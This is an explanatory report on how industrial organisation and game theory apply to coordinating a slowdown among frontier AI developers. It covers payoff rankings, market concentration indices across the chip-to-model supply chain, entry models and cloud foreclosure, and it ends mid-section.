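# Economic theory for AI policy: industrial organisation, game theory and coordination problems

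## The economic ideas that the analysis needs

Economic theory for AI policy rests on three older bodies of work. Industrial organisation is the study of how firms compete and how market structure shapes their behaviour. Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. The economics of regulation compares the ways a government can change private behaviour. Analysts of AI now use all three mainly to ask whether frontier developers (the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far) should slow down together, and what would make them do it.

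In July 2026, 1,171 employees of these companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request that the US government support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wrote that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. In September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a coordinated slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI also thought development had to slow. Even when both companies want to slow down, they may not do so, because each may do best by waiting for the other.

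Economics adds a way of predicting behaviour from incentives. An analyst lists what each party can do, writes down what each would gain or lose under every combination of choices, and works out which combination would last. The theory doesn't supply the payoffs, meaning how much each party values each outcome, or the risks, such as the chance that a rushed model causes a disaster. It can't check them either. If the true chance of disaster is 5% and the analyst enters 0.5%, the calculation won't reveal the error, and the resulting advice may be the opposite of what it should be.

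The analysis also needs an assumption about companies' motives. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) mostly treats companies as if they cared only about profit, though it calls this implausible. It does so because other motives, such as not wanting to hurt people, rarely make companies less careful, so a profit-only model describes something close to the worst case. (The paper also warns that treating companies this way can help make them so.) A profit-only company is probably not quite the worst case, because a founder who wants the glory of being first, or who distrusts every rival, may race harder than profit alone would justify.

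### Five terms

An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people who did not choose it. If a developer skips a security test to save a month, and criminals later use its model to break into a bank, the bank bears the loss. Externalities like this distort decisions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that releasing a model two months early earns its developer $1 billion and adds one percentage point to the chance of an accident costing $400 billion. The expected harm is $4 billion. If lawsuits and lost business would cost the developer only $30 billion of the $400 billion, its own expected loss is $0.3 billion. Releasing early therefore gives the developer an expected gain of $0.7 billion, while society as a whole, including the developer, has an expected loss of $3 billion. The developer would wait only if it had to bear more than $100 billion of the damage, a quarter of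 the total. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, classed the extreme risks of AI as externalities and thought them unusually hard to manage because the harm may cross borders and generations.

A good is public if its provider cannot stop others from using it and one person's use leaves no less for everyone else. A published method for detecting deception in AI models is an example, because any rival can use it for free. Each developer would therefore like someone else to pay for the research. A method that its inventor keeps secret is not a public good, which is one reason publishing safety work matters as much as funding it.

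An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own, and it is not necessarily a good outcome. If every developer releases a new model twice a year, and any developer that switched to once a year would lose its customers, then releasing twice a year is an equilibrium, even if all of them would prefer to release less often.

A dominant strategy is the choice that serves a player best whatever the others do. If a developer gains by buying more chips whether or not its rivals hold back, buying more is its dominant strategy.

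Market power is the ability to raise prices or worsen terms without losing so many customers that doing so becomes unprofitable. For example, a company selling the only model that can do a valuable job could double its price and keep most of its customers. Askell and colleagues note that the further ahead a front-runner is, the less reason it has to trade safety for speed, so some market power may make developers more cautious. But rivals that agree to slow down may also gain power over their customers, which is the traditional complaint against cartels.

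### Three games and three remedies

Suppose two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each player faces four possible outcomes, which have standard names: the reward R when both cooperate, the punishment P when both defect, the temptation T for defecting against a cooperator, and the sucker's payoff S for cooperating against a defector. The three standard games differ in how the players rank these outcomes. The numbers in the table come from Clifton (2020), *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*.

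| Game | Ranking | R, S, T, P | Equilibria | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | −1, −3, 0, −2 | Both defect | Change the payoffs |
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | 3, 0, 2, 1 | Both cooperate, or both defect (and an unstable mixture) | Assure each player about the other |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | 0, −1, 1, −10 | One yields and the other does not, or both randomise | Fix a rule on who yields |

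In the prisoner's dilemma, a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers to free either one if he confesses while his partner stays silent. If the partner stays silent, a suspect serves no time by confessing and one year by staying silent. If the partner confesses, he serves two years by confessing and three by staying silent. Confessing is therefore dominant, so both confess and serve two years each, when they would have served one each if both had stayed silent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the argument needs only the premise that each player knows his own payoffs, which here are years in prison. Better information about the partner or a sincere conversation beforehand therefore doesn't change the outcome, but changing the payoffs can. If every confession brought a penalty worth more than one year, staying silent would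 be the better choice in both cases, which is roughly what a gang achieves when it punishes informers.

The penalty for defecting has to exceed both T − R, the gain from defecting against a cooperator, and P − S, the gain from defecting against a defector. In other versions of the game, these two amounts differ. If the penalty is larger than T − R but smaller than P − S, a player no longer gains by cheating a cooperator but still loses by being the only one to cooperate. The game becomes a stag hunt, and each player still needs reason to expect that the other will cooperate.

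In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Let p be the probability a hunter assigns to the partner going for the stag. The expected payoff is 3p from going for the stag and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from going for a hare, so the stag is the better choice only when p is above one half. A hunter who is sure the partner will come has no reason to defect, so only doubt about the partner prevents cooperation. The remedy is assurance, which is any evidence that raises p above the threshold, such as visible preparations or an inspection. The threshold is higher when the safe choice is more attractive. If a hare were worth 2 whatever the partner did, p would have to exceed two thirds.

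In Chicken, two drivers head straight at each other. The one who swerves loses face, and a crash is the worst result for both. Each driver wants to do the opposite of what the other does, and each prefers the equilibrium in which the other swerves. If they have no way of settling who gives way, they may end up randomising. With the table's numbers, each then drives on with probability one tenth, they crash once in a hundred meetings, and the average payoff is −0.1. If they instead toss a coin to decide who swerves, and both honour the result, the average payoff is 0 and they never crash. The remedy is therefore to settle who gives way through a right of way, a queue or taking turns.

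Without such a rule, each driver in chicken gains by committing first, for instance by throwing the steering wheel out of the window in plain view, and the danger is that both may do it at once. Clifton points out that transparency can reduce or increase this danger. It lets one side spot a dangerous commitment while the other is still preparing it, but it also gives each side more reason to commit, because a commitment that nobody can see is hardly worth making.

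Clifton also uses a quick test from the sociologists Macy and Flache to tell the games apart. They call T − R greed and P − S fear. The prisoner's dilemma has both, the stag hunt has only fear, and chicken has only greed. An analyst can ask whether each player would defect against a rival that was sure to cooperate, which indicates greed, and whether it would defect against a rival that was sure to defect, which indicates fear. If the answer to both is no, there is no dilemma to solve.

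Two players can both end up defecting even if only one of them has the preferences of a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose A ranks the outcomes as in the prisoner's dilemma and B ranks them as in the stag hunt. B would prefer to cooperate if A did, but B knows that A will defect, so B defects too. Anyone who saw only their actions would think B had the same preferences as A. A race in which every developer goes as fast as it can, whatever the state of safety work, could therefore come from quite different preferences.

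Askell and colleagues name five factors that help companies to cooperate. Four correspond to the payoffs: large shared gains (a high R), limited losses for a lone cooperator (an S that is not too low), little advantage from cheating (a low T) and large shared losses when everybody defects (a low P). The fifth is trust, which corresponds to p in the stag hunt. This suggests a limit to what trust can achieve, since in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma defecting is the better choice whatever the value of p.

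The qualification "single round" matters because people may play differently when the game is repeated. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher first ran the game as an experiment at the Rand Corporation in 1950. They had two colleagues play it a hundred times, and the pair did not settle into constant defection. John Nash commented at the time that repeated play without a fixed end is a different game, in which the threat of lasting retaliation can sustain cooperation.

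### The players

Companies in the AI industry have different roles and interests, so a model with two identical players describes it poorly. Chip makers sell processors to every developer, so a slower race may mean fewer orders for them. They are also a bottleneck in the supply chain. Siegmann (2023), in *Economics and AI Risk*, describes the development of the most advanced chips as relatively centralised. The paper also recounts that the United States put export controls on some of Nvidia's chips in 2022 and that the company found ways around them. Cloud companies own data centres and rent out computing power, so they benefit from heavy use and can see who is running very large jobs. Frontier developers decide how fast to train and when to release. A company with several of these roles, such as Google, which designs chips, rents out computing power and trains frontier models, may have conflicting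 interests in a slowdown.

States regulate companies and also compete with one another, so leaving them out of an analysis can change its conclusion. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued in November that the right choices by developers and the societies governing them could make the risks very small. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, read this as confidence in a mainly domestic slowdown and disagreed. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that reaching very low risk would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, so a deal between states is likely to be necessary. Part of this dispute is about how hard the technical problem is, which game theory cannot settle. But a model whose only players are American companies leaves out China, the rival on which Lifland's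 conclusion depends.

AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps on a user's behalf, are the newest players. Clifton expects them to differ from human negotiators in how credibly they can commit, whether they can modify themselves or create successors, and how well they can model one another.

### How the enquiry developed

Dafoe wrote the 2018 agenda at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and divided the field into the technical landscape, the politics of AI and the design of ideal institutions. Its central economic idea is the technology race, defined as a contest with large gains from relative advantage, which tempts contestants to sacrifice safety to get ahead. Dafoe also conjectured that cooperation is more likely when the parties see a strong common interest, trust each other, agree on what compliance means, can verify it easily, risk little if betrayed and gain little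 by betraying. Dafoe thought AI looked worse than other fields on the last four conditions, but might do better on common interest if the parties came to see unrestricted racing as a threat to their existence.

Clifton's 2020 agenda, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, moved the focus towards bargaining and conflict among AI systems themselves. Siegmann's 2023 overview added more standard economic topics, including competition rules, the sharing of safety information and the supply of chips, and found that academic work was often missing. One of Siegmann's open questions concerns a rule in OpenAI's charter on who yields, as in the game of chicken. The rule commits the company to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious rival that comes close to artificial general intelligence.

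Many mainstream economists took up the subject a year later. After a workshop at Asilomar in March 2024, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal drafted a research agenda, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, covering topics from growth and wages to geopolitics and human purpose. They treat the race as a familiar externality problem that arises when researchers compete within a laboratory, laboratories within a country, and countries with one another. Their later version, *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (2025), lists nine grand challenges, including safety risks. The same three economists edited a volume of sixteen studies under the draft's title, with a chapter by Hadfield and Koh (2025) on an economy of AI agents. Only a modest share of this work concerns racing. The 2026 guide *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?* describes much of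 the literature as labour economics and still lists the effect of race dynamics on safety as an open question.

The race is an externality problem, but an externality can exist without a coordination problem, which is a situation where separate choices leave all the players worse off than a joint choice would. The developer in the numerical example above gains $0.7 billion by hurrying even if it has no rivals to coordinate with. If developers coordinated perfectly, they would pick the speed that suited them as a group, and the public might still want a slower one.

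### The order of questions

An analyst with a proposal in hand should take the questions in an order that lets each answer feed the next.

1. Who competes, and how concentrated is the market? A limit on three companies achieves little if a fourth can catch up within months.
2. How does each player rank the four outcomes? The ranking decides whether the proposal needs penalties, assurance or a rule on who yields.
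3. How much does competition speed up development? If developers would go almost as fast without rivals, ending the rivalry buys little time.
4. Would any developer slow down on its own, and would the others follow or take its customers?
5. If restraint has to be joint, what counts as a breach, who would notice it, and what would the offender lose?
6. Would the agreement also raise prices or keep newcomers out?
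7. Could a tax, a cap, a liability rule or a licence get the same result at less cost? This is also where the harm to outsiders comes back in, because an agreement among developers need not cover it.
8. Does the answer survive a change of players? A remedy that relies on a court has to be worked out afresh for states, which may answer to none, and one that relies on a fixed number of players may fail with AI agents that can copy themselves.

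## Mapping the AI industry and predicting how concentrated it becomes

A joint slowdown by the leading AI companies can fail if an outsider catches up, so the analyst needs to know which other companies could train a comparable model, what they would have to buy first, and whether their number is growing or shrinking. To find out, the analyst maps the supply chain, defines the market at each layer, measures how concentrated each market is, and identifies what causes the concentration.

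### Drawing the supply chain

The US Federal Trade Commission's staff study *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) divides the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models (with their training data) and applications. A firm is upstream of the firms that buy its inputs. Nvidia is upstream of the cloud companies, which are upstream of developers such as Anthropic, which are upstream of any business that builds a product on their models. *The AI Value Chain* (2025), by the Bennett Institute for Public Policy and the OECD, merges chips and cloud into one infrastructure layer, but an analyst of competition should separate them because chips are far more concentrated than cloud.

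The chip layer has its own supply chain. Making an AI accelerator, the kind of processor used to train large models, requires design software, high-bandwidth memory, lithography machines to print the circuits, and advanced packaging to join the memory to the processor.

The analyst then lists the companies in each layer and marks any that appear in more than one, such as Google, because they may be supplying their own competitors.

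### Measuring concentration

Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares. If five firms have 35%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 10%, the index is 1,225 + 625 + 400 + 100 + 100 = 2,450. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, here about four.

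US agencies call a market highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800. High concentration isn't illegal in itself, but the agencies presume a merger illegal if it leaves the index above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). They also presume a merger illegal if it gives the merged firm a market share above 30% and raises the index by more than 100, according to the law firm Cravath. The merging firms can try to rebut either presumption.

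Merging firms with shares a and b raises the index by 2ab. If the two smallest firms in the example merged, the index would rise by 200 to 2,650, and the presumption would apply. The merger would have narrowly avoided the presumption under the 2010 guidelines, which required an index above 2,500 and a rise of more than 200. The lower thresholds date from 2023, and WilmerHale's *Here to Stay?* (2025) reported that the agencies confirmed in February 2025 that they would keep them.

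Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied the index to every layer of the industry, using figures current in July 2026. For accelerators, the paper gives only the leading firm's share, 86%, but that is enough to bound the index. The leader contributes 86² = 7,396, and the other 14% can add at most 14² = 196.

| Layer | Leading share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Models, by use on one platform | 19% (largest provider) | about 1,150 |
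| Cloud computing | 63% (three largest) | 1,410 |
| Chip design software | 74% (three largest) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (largest firm) | 4,174 |
| AI accelerators | 86% (largest firm) | 7,396 to 7,592 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |

On these figures, models are the least concentrated layer, although they attract most of the public argument. Akimitsu concludes that the debate about competition in AI focuses on the wrong layer. The evidence is strong for chips, but the conclusion about models depends on what counts as the market.

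### Deciding what counts as the market

Competition authorities define a market by asking what else customers could buy. They imagine that one company owns every product in a proposed market and raises prices by, say, 5%. If the company would lose money because too many customers would switch to other products, the proposed market is too narrow and should include those products.

Defining a market too broadly hides concentration. Suppose one firm sells all the models lawyers use, another sells all the models programmers use, and the two groups spend equal amounts. Each group faces a monopoly, with a concentration index of 10,000, but the index for both groups combined is 5,000. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found a similar pattern on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. During 2025 the index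 was between 3,000 and 5,000 for many kinds of use, including programming and health, and close to 8,000 for translation, but much lower for all uses together. They don't claim that each kind of use is a market in the legal sense. It may not be, since a customer unhappy with the most popular translation model could try a general one.

The model row in the table also comes from OpenRouter, which handles only about 2% of the world's AI use, according to Borri, Tsyvinski and Liu's *AI Premium*. OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers, many of them at start-ups, and the figures don't include large companies that buy directly from OpenAI.

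OpenRouter's shares also measure tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, rather than revenue. Akimitsu reports that Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, had about 66% of OpenRouter's use in July 2026. If those models cost a tenth as much per token as the rest, they would account for about 16% of the revenue. Token shares therefore show whose models people use, but are a poorer guide than revenue shares to who can pay for the next training run.

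Both measures include too many firms for assessing a proposed slowdown. They cover any firm whose model is good enough for customers to switch to, but what matters for safety is which firms could train a more capable one. Akimitsu also computes an index from the number of frontier models each organisation released, and gets about 490 for 2025, the same as for about twenty developers of equal size. But that sample contains 164 models, and most of them can't have been close to the best. If only three organisations of equal weight could train a model at the highest level, the index for that group would be 3,333.

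A more useful list gives how many months each developer would need to match today's best model. A slowdown has to include every developer whose lag is shorter than the slowdown itself. Activant Capital's *Inference is Accelerating* (August 2026) estimated from benchmark scores that the leading open-weight model was about six months behind. If three companies stopped for a year, a developer six months behind that kept its pace would catch up after six months and be ahead by the end of the year.

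### What pushes the industry towards few firms

Training a model is a fixed cost, which a developer pays once however many people use it. Suppose training costs $1 billion and running the model costs $1 per million tokens. A developer that sells 100 trillion tokens over the model's life must charge $11 per million to break even, including $10 to cover training. One that sells ten times as many can break even at $2. The larger seller can therefore set a price that would drive the smaller one out of business. If two developers had identical models, each would undercut the other until the price approached $1, and neither would recover its training cost. A market like this can support several developers only if customers see real differences between their models, or if the developers avoid a price war.

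The time to recover the cost is also short. Demirer and colleagues found that the most-used model on OpenRouter typically kept its position for only a few months.

According to Akimitsu's summary, Korinek and Vipra (2025) find that the market for foundation models (large, general-purpose models) has a structural tendency towards concentration because of economies of scale and scope in computing power, data and talent. Economies of scope are savings from making several products together. The developer of a general model can spread its costs across sales to lawyers, programmers and hospitals, while a specialist has to recover its costs from one of those groups.

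Learning from use could strengthen the tendency towards concentration. Customers' requests show a developer where its model fails, and if it may train on them, the next model improves and attracts more customers. Data from OpenRouter suggests that this effect is weak or easily overcome. The ten most used models there in December 2025 had about 60% of all use, and none of them had existed in February. Anthropic and Google together had more than half of all use for most of that year, but what they had learned from their users didn't stop xAI from taking a substantial share from both after it released a cheap coding model in August.

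Switching costs are what a customer loses by changing supplier, such as the time spent rewriting prompts and retesting software. If they are high, a developer can keep its customers after a better model appears. Demirer and colleagues found that the share of businesses using more than one model in a month on Microsoft's Azure cloud rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. Most of those businesses still relied on a single model for over 90% of their use, and the researchers interpret this pattern as experimentation. It is weak evidence about loyalty to a supplier, because nearly all the widely used models on Azure at the time came from OpenAI. A business that used two models there was probably using two of OpenAI's, and the data did not include any business it gave to Google or Anthropic.

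High concentration doesn't prove market power. A firm may have a large market share because customers prefer its product, and it may lose them as soon as it raises the price. Akimitsu repeats this warning from the economist Carl Shapiro, who argues that the important question is why concentration rose.

### How many developers a market can support

A simple entry model shows how these forces determine the number of firms. Let S be the size of the market, and suppose the price is 1 − Q/S when firms offer a total quantity Q, with zero running costs. Each of n identical firms chooses the quantity that maximises its own profit, taking the others' quantities as given. In equilibrium, each firm sells S/(n + 1) at a price of 1/(n + 1) and earns S/(n + 1)² before paying a fixed cost F. Firms keep entering as long as the next one would earn enough to cover F.

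| Market size S | Fixed cost F | Firms that survive | Each earns | Each would earn with one more firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 2 | 11.1 | 6.3 |
| 400 | 10 | 5 | 11.1 | 8.2 |
| 400 | 40 | 2 | 44.4 | 25.0 |

The number of surviving firms is the square root of S/F, minus one, rounded down. If the market size S quadruples while the fixed cost F stays the same, the number of firms goes from two to five. If F also quadruples, the number stays at two.

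*Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), by the economist John Sutton, explains why firms' costs may rise as their market grows. A sunk cost is one that a firm can't recover by leaving the market. Some sunk costs are exogenous, meaning that technology sets them, such as the cost of building the smallest efficient salt works. Others are endogenous, because firms choose how much to spend to make their products more attractive. Advertising and research are the classic cases, and spending on larger training runs is another. A larger market makes such spending more worthwhile, so firms spend more, and the extra revenue covers this spending instead of supporting more firms.

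Suppose one firm in the table's markets can spend 40 instead of 10, build a clearly better model, and earn 15% of S. In the market of 100, it would earn 15 and make a loss of 25. In the market of 400, it would earn 60 and make a profit of 20, compared with 1.1 if it spent 10, so it spends the 40. Once its rivals match it, only two firms can cover their costs. Sutton's argument predicts that the number of big spenders stays low however large the market becomes, though small firms can still survive by selling cheap products at the edge of the market.

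To apply this to AI, an analyst needs the growth rates of S and F. The Atlanta Fed (2026), a regional arm of the US central bank, reports that American firms expect to spend $2,068 per employee on AI in 2026, up about 50% from $1,358 in 2025. The total is roughly $280 billion, though only part of it reaches model developers. Akimitsu cites an estimate that the computing power used in training has doubled about every six months. Training spending rises more slowly because computing gets cheaper. Suppose, for illustration, that the cost of a leading training run doubles every year while the market grows by half. Starting from S = 400 and F = 10, the number of surviving firms falls from five to four after one year, three after two years and two after four, although the market is by then five times as large.

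The result is sensitive to the assumed growth rates, and the model leaves out funding that can keep unprofitable developers in business. Google can pay for training out of its other profits. A start-up can lose money for years if its investors expect large returns later, and a government may support a developer for reasons of its own. The number of frontier developers can therefore stay above the break-even number for some time, depending on how long this funding lasts.

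Double counting can also inflate S. If a cloud company invests $4 billion in a developer that must spend the money on the company's cloud, the company records $4 billion of cloud revenue even though no final customer has paid anything.

### One or two winners, or many rivals

The argument for tipping is that costs keep rising, the leaders attract the most revenue, and everyone else drops out one by one. The supply figures partly fit this. Demirer and colleagues counted 43 organisations with models on OpenRouter at the start of 2025 and 85 by December. But the number with closed models, which customers could use only on the creator's terms, had stayed at ten since April. Almost all the newcomers released open-weight models. This pattern is close to the small group of big spenders and growing fringe that Sutton's theory predicts.

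The case against tipping starts with falling prices. The price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years. Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed ones with the same benchmark scores. Falling prices alone don't prove that competition is strong, since a monopolist also passes on some of its savings when its costs fall. But there is direct evidence of competition in open-weight models. Anyone with enough processors can download one and sell access to it, and the number of companies selling access to models on OpenRouter rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025.

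Even that competition is weaker than the theory of identical goods predicts. Demirer and colleagues estimated that when a company raises its price for an open-weight model by 1%, its sales fall by about 1.1%. A seller that set its price by this figure would charge about ten times its running cost. The estimate probably misses customers who take weeks to switch, because it comes from day-to-day price changes.

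Open-weight competition affects the prices of closed models much less. Weighted by use, closed models changed price in 0.9% of weeks and open-weight ones in 10.5%, and new closed models often entered at their predecessors' prices. *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, describes an economic model that may explain why. In it, customers who gain little from quality take the cheap open-weight model and those who gain a lot stay with the premium one, so the premium seller's best response is to cut prices mainly for customers in between. An open-weight rival six months behind therefore competes away the profit on last year's capability, and the leader has to earn its premium in the months before rivals catch up.

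Open-weight rivals make the whole market less concentrated, but they can make the frontier more concentrated. In the entry model with S = 400 and F = 40, two firms survive. If open-weight models reduce what the frontier can earn by 40%, S falls to 240. Each of two firms would then earn 26.7, which is less than F, so there is room for only one. Encouraging open-weight models to weaken the leading firms could therefore reduce the number of firms at the frontier.

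A market is contestable if the threat of entry restrains the firms already in it, which requires that an entrant can leave without losing much. The market for access to open-weight models is close to contestable because a company that leaves can rent out or sell its processors. Training the models is less contestable because a developer can't recover the money spent on a failed run. The supply of new open-weight models depends on developers who pay for training and then let other companies sell access to the result. If those developers stopped, the companies selling access would have only ageing models to offer.

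Differences between models also make a single winner less likely. No model led in every kind of use on OpenRouter. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of its previous model fell by almost as much as use of the new one rose, while use of OpenAI's and Google's leading models hardly changed. Customers evidently didn't regard the companies' models as interchangeable. In Sutton's theory, such differences limit how far firms escalate their spending, because a firm that outspends everyone wins only the customers who want its kind of model.

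On balance, the evidence points to a small group of developers at the frontier and a large fringe of cheaper competitors several months behind. It doesn't support a confident forecast of one or two winners, which would require a mechanism that makes a lead grow over time. The most plausible mechanism is AI that speeds up research on the next AI, but this can't be tested with data on the 2025 market. If the market did begin to tip toward one developer, the best outsiders would probably fall further behind, and the leader would probably raise its prices without losing customers. How the number of developers affects the risk of an accident is a separate question, because a more competitive market isn't necessarily safer.

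### Vertical integration and foreclosure

Vertical integration, where one company operates at several layers of the supply chain, can be good for customers. Suppose a chip maker and a cloud company are both monopolists with no production costs, and customers buy 100 − P units at price P. If the companies are separate, the chip maker charges 50, the cloud company adds its own margin, and customers pay 75 and buy 25 units. If they merge, the most profitable price is 50 and customers buy 50 units. Total profit also rises, from 1,875 to 2,500. The merger solves a problem that economists call double marginalisation.

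The danger is foreclosure, which means using control of an input to deny it to rivals or supply it on worse terms. For example, a cloud company that owns part of one AI developer might refuse to supply computing power to a rival developer. Analysts test for foreclosure by asking whether the company could foreclose, whether it would gain from it, and whether competition would suffer.

A firm can foreclose a rival by withholding an input only if the rival can't get that input elsewhere. A refusal by one of the three large cloud companies may therefore achieve little, while a refusal by the only supplier of lithography machines would be decisive.

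A cloud company that owns part of one AI developer gains from cutting off a rival developer only if its extra income exceeds the income it loses from the rival. Suppose the company earns $3 billion a year by renting processors to developer R and owns 25% of developer P. If it cut R off, enough of R's customers would move to P to raise P's profit by $4 billion, and the company's share of that would be $1 billion. P would also rent more processors, which would bring the company another $0.9 billion. The total gain of $1.9 billion is less than the $3 billion it would lose, so it keeps supplying R. If it owned more than 52.5% of P, cutting R off would be more profitable.

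But if processors are scarce and other customers are waiting to buy them at the same price, the cloud company loses nothing by refusing R, so any stake in P, however small, makes refusal profitable. R is also less likely to find another supplier during a shortage. Tests for foreclosure should therefore focus on periods when computing power is scarce.

The FTC's staff study covered three partnerships with this structure. Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion. In return, the cloud companies received equity or rights to a share of revenue. The developers committed to spend much of the money on their investors' clouds. At least one contract effectively barred the developer from releasing a new model on its own service before it appeared on its partner's. Terms like these can also foreclose rival cloud companies,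 which may lose the chance to serve a very large customer.

Staff also found evidence of scarcity. In 2023 one cloud company wrote internally that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed processors for short periods. Staff suggested that a cloud company might consider limiting supply to developers other than its partner, a form of foreclosure, but they didn't find that any had done so, and the study was not a formal economic analysis. A shortage alone would also make developers wait. To distinguish foreclosure from a shortage, an investigator would compare waiting times for partners and non-partners that asked for the same amount at the same time and offered the same price. If the non-partners waited longer, foreclosure would become the more likely explanation.

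The FTC's figures stop in January 2025, and the ties have changed since. Demirer and colleagues note that Microsoft's cloud later began to offer Anthropic's models, which makes exclusive pairs of one cloud and one developer look less likely. Integration may also be spreading to the marketplaces. According to *The AI Model Wars Are Creating a Market for Routers*, by the software vendor DualEntry, the payments company Stripe agreed in August 2026 to buy OpenRouter, and Nvidia reportedly agreed to pay $12.9 billion for Hugging Face, the main site for downloading open-weight models. If the Nvidia deal goes through, it will raise the question of whether Nvidia could gain by making it harder to find models that run best on rivals' chips.

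Further upstream, a supply cut-off is a bigger threat than a high price. If an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in its price raises that cost by about θ%. Gallium, a metal that some chips require, makes up a negligible share of their cost, so even a steep price rise would barely make them more expensive, but losing the supply would stop their production. China makes about 99% of the world's primary gallium and banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024.

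Akimitsu argues that antitrust law can't reach these chokepoints because foreign companies or states control them. This is slightly overstated, because US agencies can act against a foreign company whose conduct harms American customers. But being the only firm able to make a machine is not illegal, so governments mostly use export controls and subsidies. The same concentration could make a slowdown in AI development easier to enforce, because developers that had never joined an agreement would still need chips from the same few suppliers. A limit applied through those suppliers could bind them too, though it wouldn't affect chips they already owned.

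## Working out which game AI developers are playing

After identifying which companies could train a frontier model, the analyst has to work out what each would do if the others slowed down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gave a common answer, calling the situation "the classic prisoner's dilemma" because AI may be safer if everyone slows down together, but any company or country that slows down alone risks defeat.

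This argument rests on two comparisons. Slowing down together beats racing together (R > P), and when rivals race, racing beats slowing down alone (P > S). Both are also true in a stag hunt. A prisoner's dilemma also requires that a company would rather race while its rivals slow down than slow down with them (T > R). Axios doesn't address this third comparison, which determines whether the companies need penalties or only assurance that their rivals will slow down too.

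Researchers disagree about which game AI developers are playing. Abraham, Kavner and Moon call it a prisoner's dilemma in their RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Katzke and Futerman (2024) concluded that the race between states to build superintelligence is a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of scenarios for testing AI models, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas, brinkmanship as chicken, and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. But the type of scenario isn't enough to identify the game, because the same scenario can be any of these games depending on the payoffs.

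### An example with two developers

Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 100, and each chooses to be Careful or Fast. If they choose the same speed, each has a half chance of winning. If only one is Fast, it wins with probability 0.8. A catastrophe leaves both with nothing, but can't happen if both are Careful. Let a be the chance of catastrophe when one developer is Fast, and b the chance when both are. Each payoff is 100 times the chance of winning times the chance of avoiding a catastrophe:

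- Both Careful: R = 50
- Fast against a Careful rival: T = 80(1 − a)
- Careful against a Fast rival: S = 20(1 − a)
- Both Fast: P = 50(1 − b)

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, T is 0.9 × 80 = 72, P is 0.8 × 50 = 40, and S is 0.9 × 20 = 18. The ranking is T > R > P > S, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma, though other levels of risk can lead to other games.

| a | b | T | R | P | S | Game | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
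| 0.1 | 0.2 | 72 | 50 | 40 | 18 | Prisoner's dilemma | Penalty for being Fast |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 48 | 50 | 20 | 12 | Stag hunt | Assurance |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 72 | 50 | 10 | 18 | Chicken | Rule on who yields |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 48 | 50 | 10 | 12 | Careful is dominant | None needed |

The prize and the odds of winning are the same in every row. Developers act on the risks they perceive, so a change in their beliefs is enough to change which game they are playing and which remedy it needs.

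The analyst doesn't need to know the exact risks to identify the game. A developer would race against a Careful rival if a is below 0.375, and against a Fast rival if b is below 0.6 + 0.4a. If every credible estimate of a lies between 1% and 20%, the developer is tempted to race against a Careful rival whichever estimate is right. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly warns readers to consider only the order of the numbers in its payoff tables.

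The sizes do matter for choosing how strong the remedy should be. In the prisoner's dilemma row, being Fast gains a developer 22 whatever its rival does, so a penalty above 22 makes Careful dominant. In the stag hunt row, being Careful gains a developer 2 if its rival is also Careful and loses it 8 if its rival is Fast, so it should be Careful only if it is more than 80% sure that its rival will be. A penalty of 4 for being Fast would lower that threshold to 40%, so a penalty too small to make Careful dominant can still make assurance much easier.

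In the chicken row, developers that randomise would each be Fast 73% of the time, with about a 47% chance of catastrophe. A rule that lets only one of them be Fast cuts that chance to 10%. The pair would do better still if both were Careful, getting 50 each instead of an average of 45. A penalty above 22 would also lead both to be Careful.

### How the two risks combine

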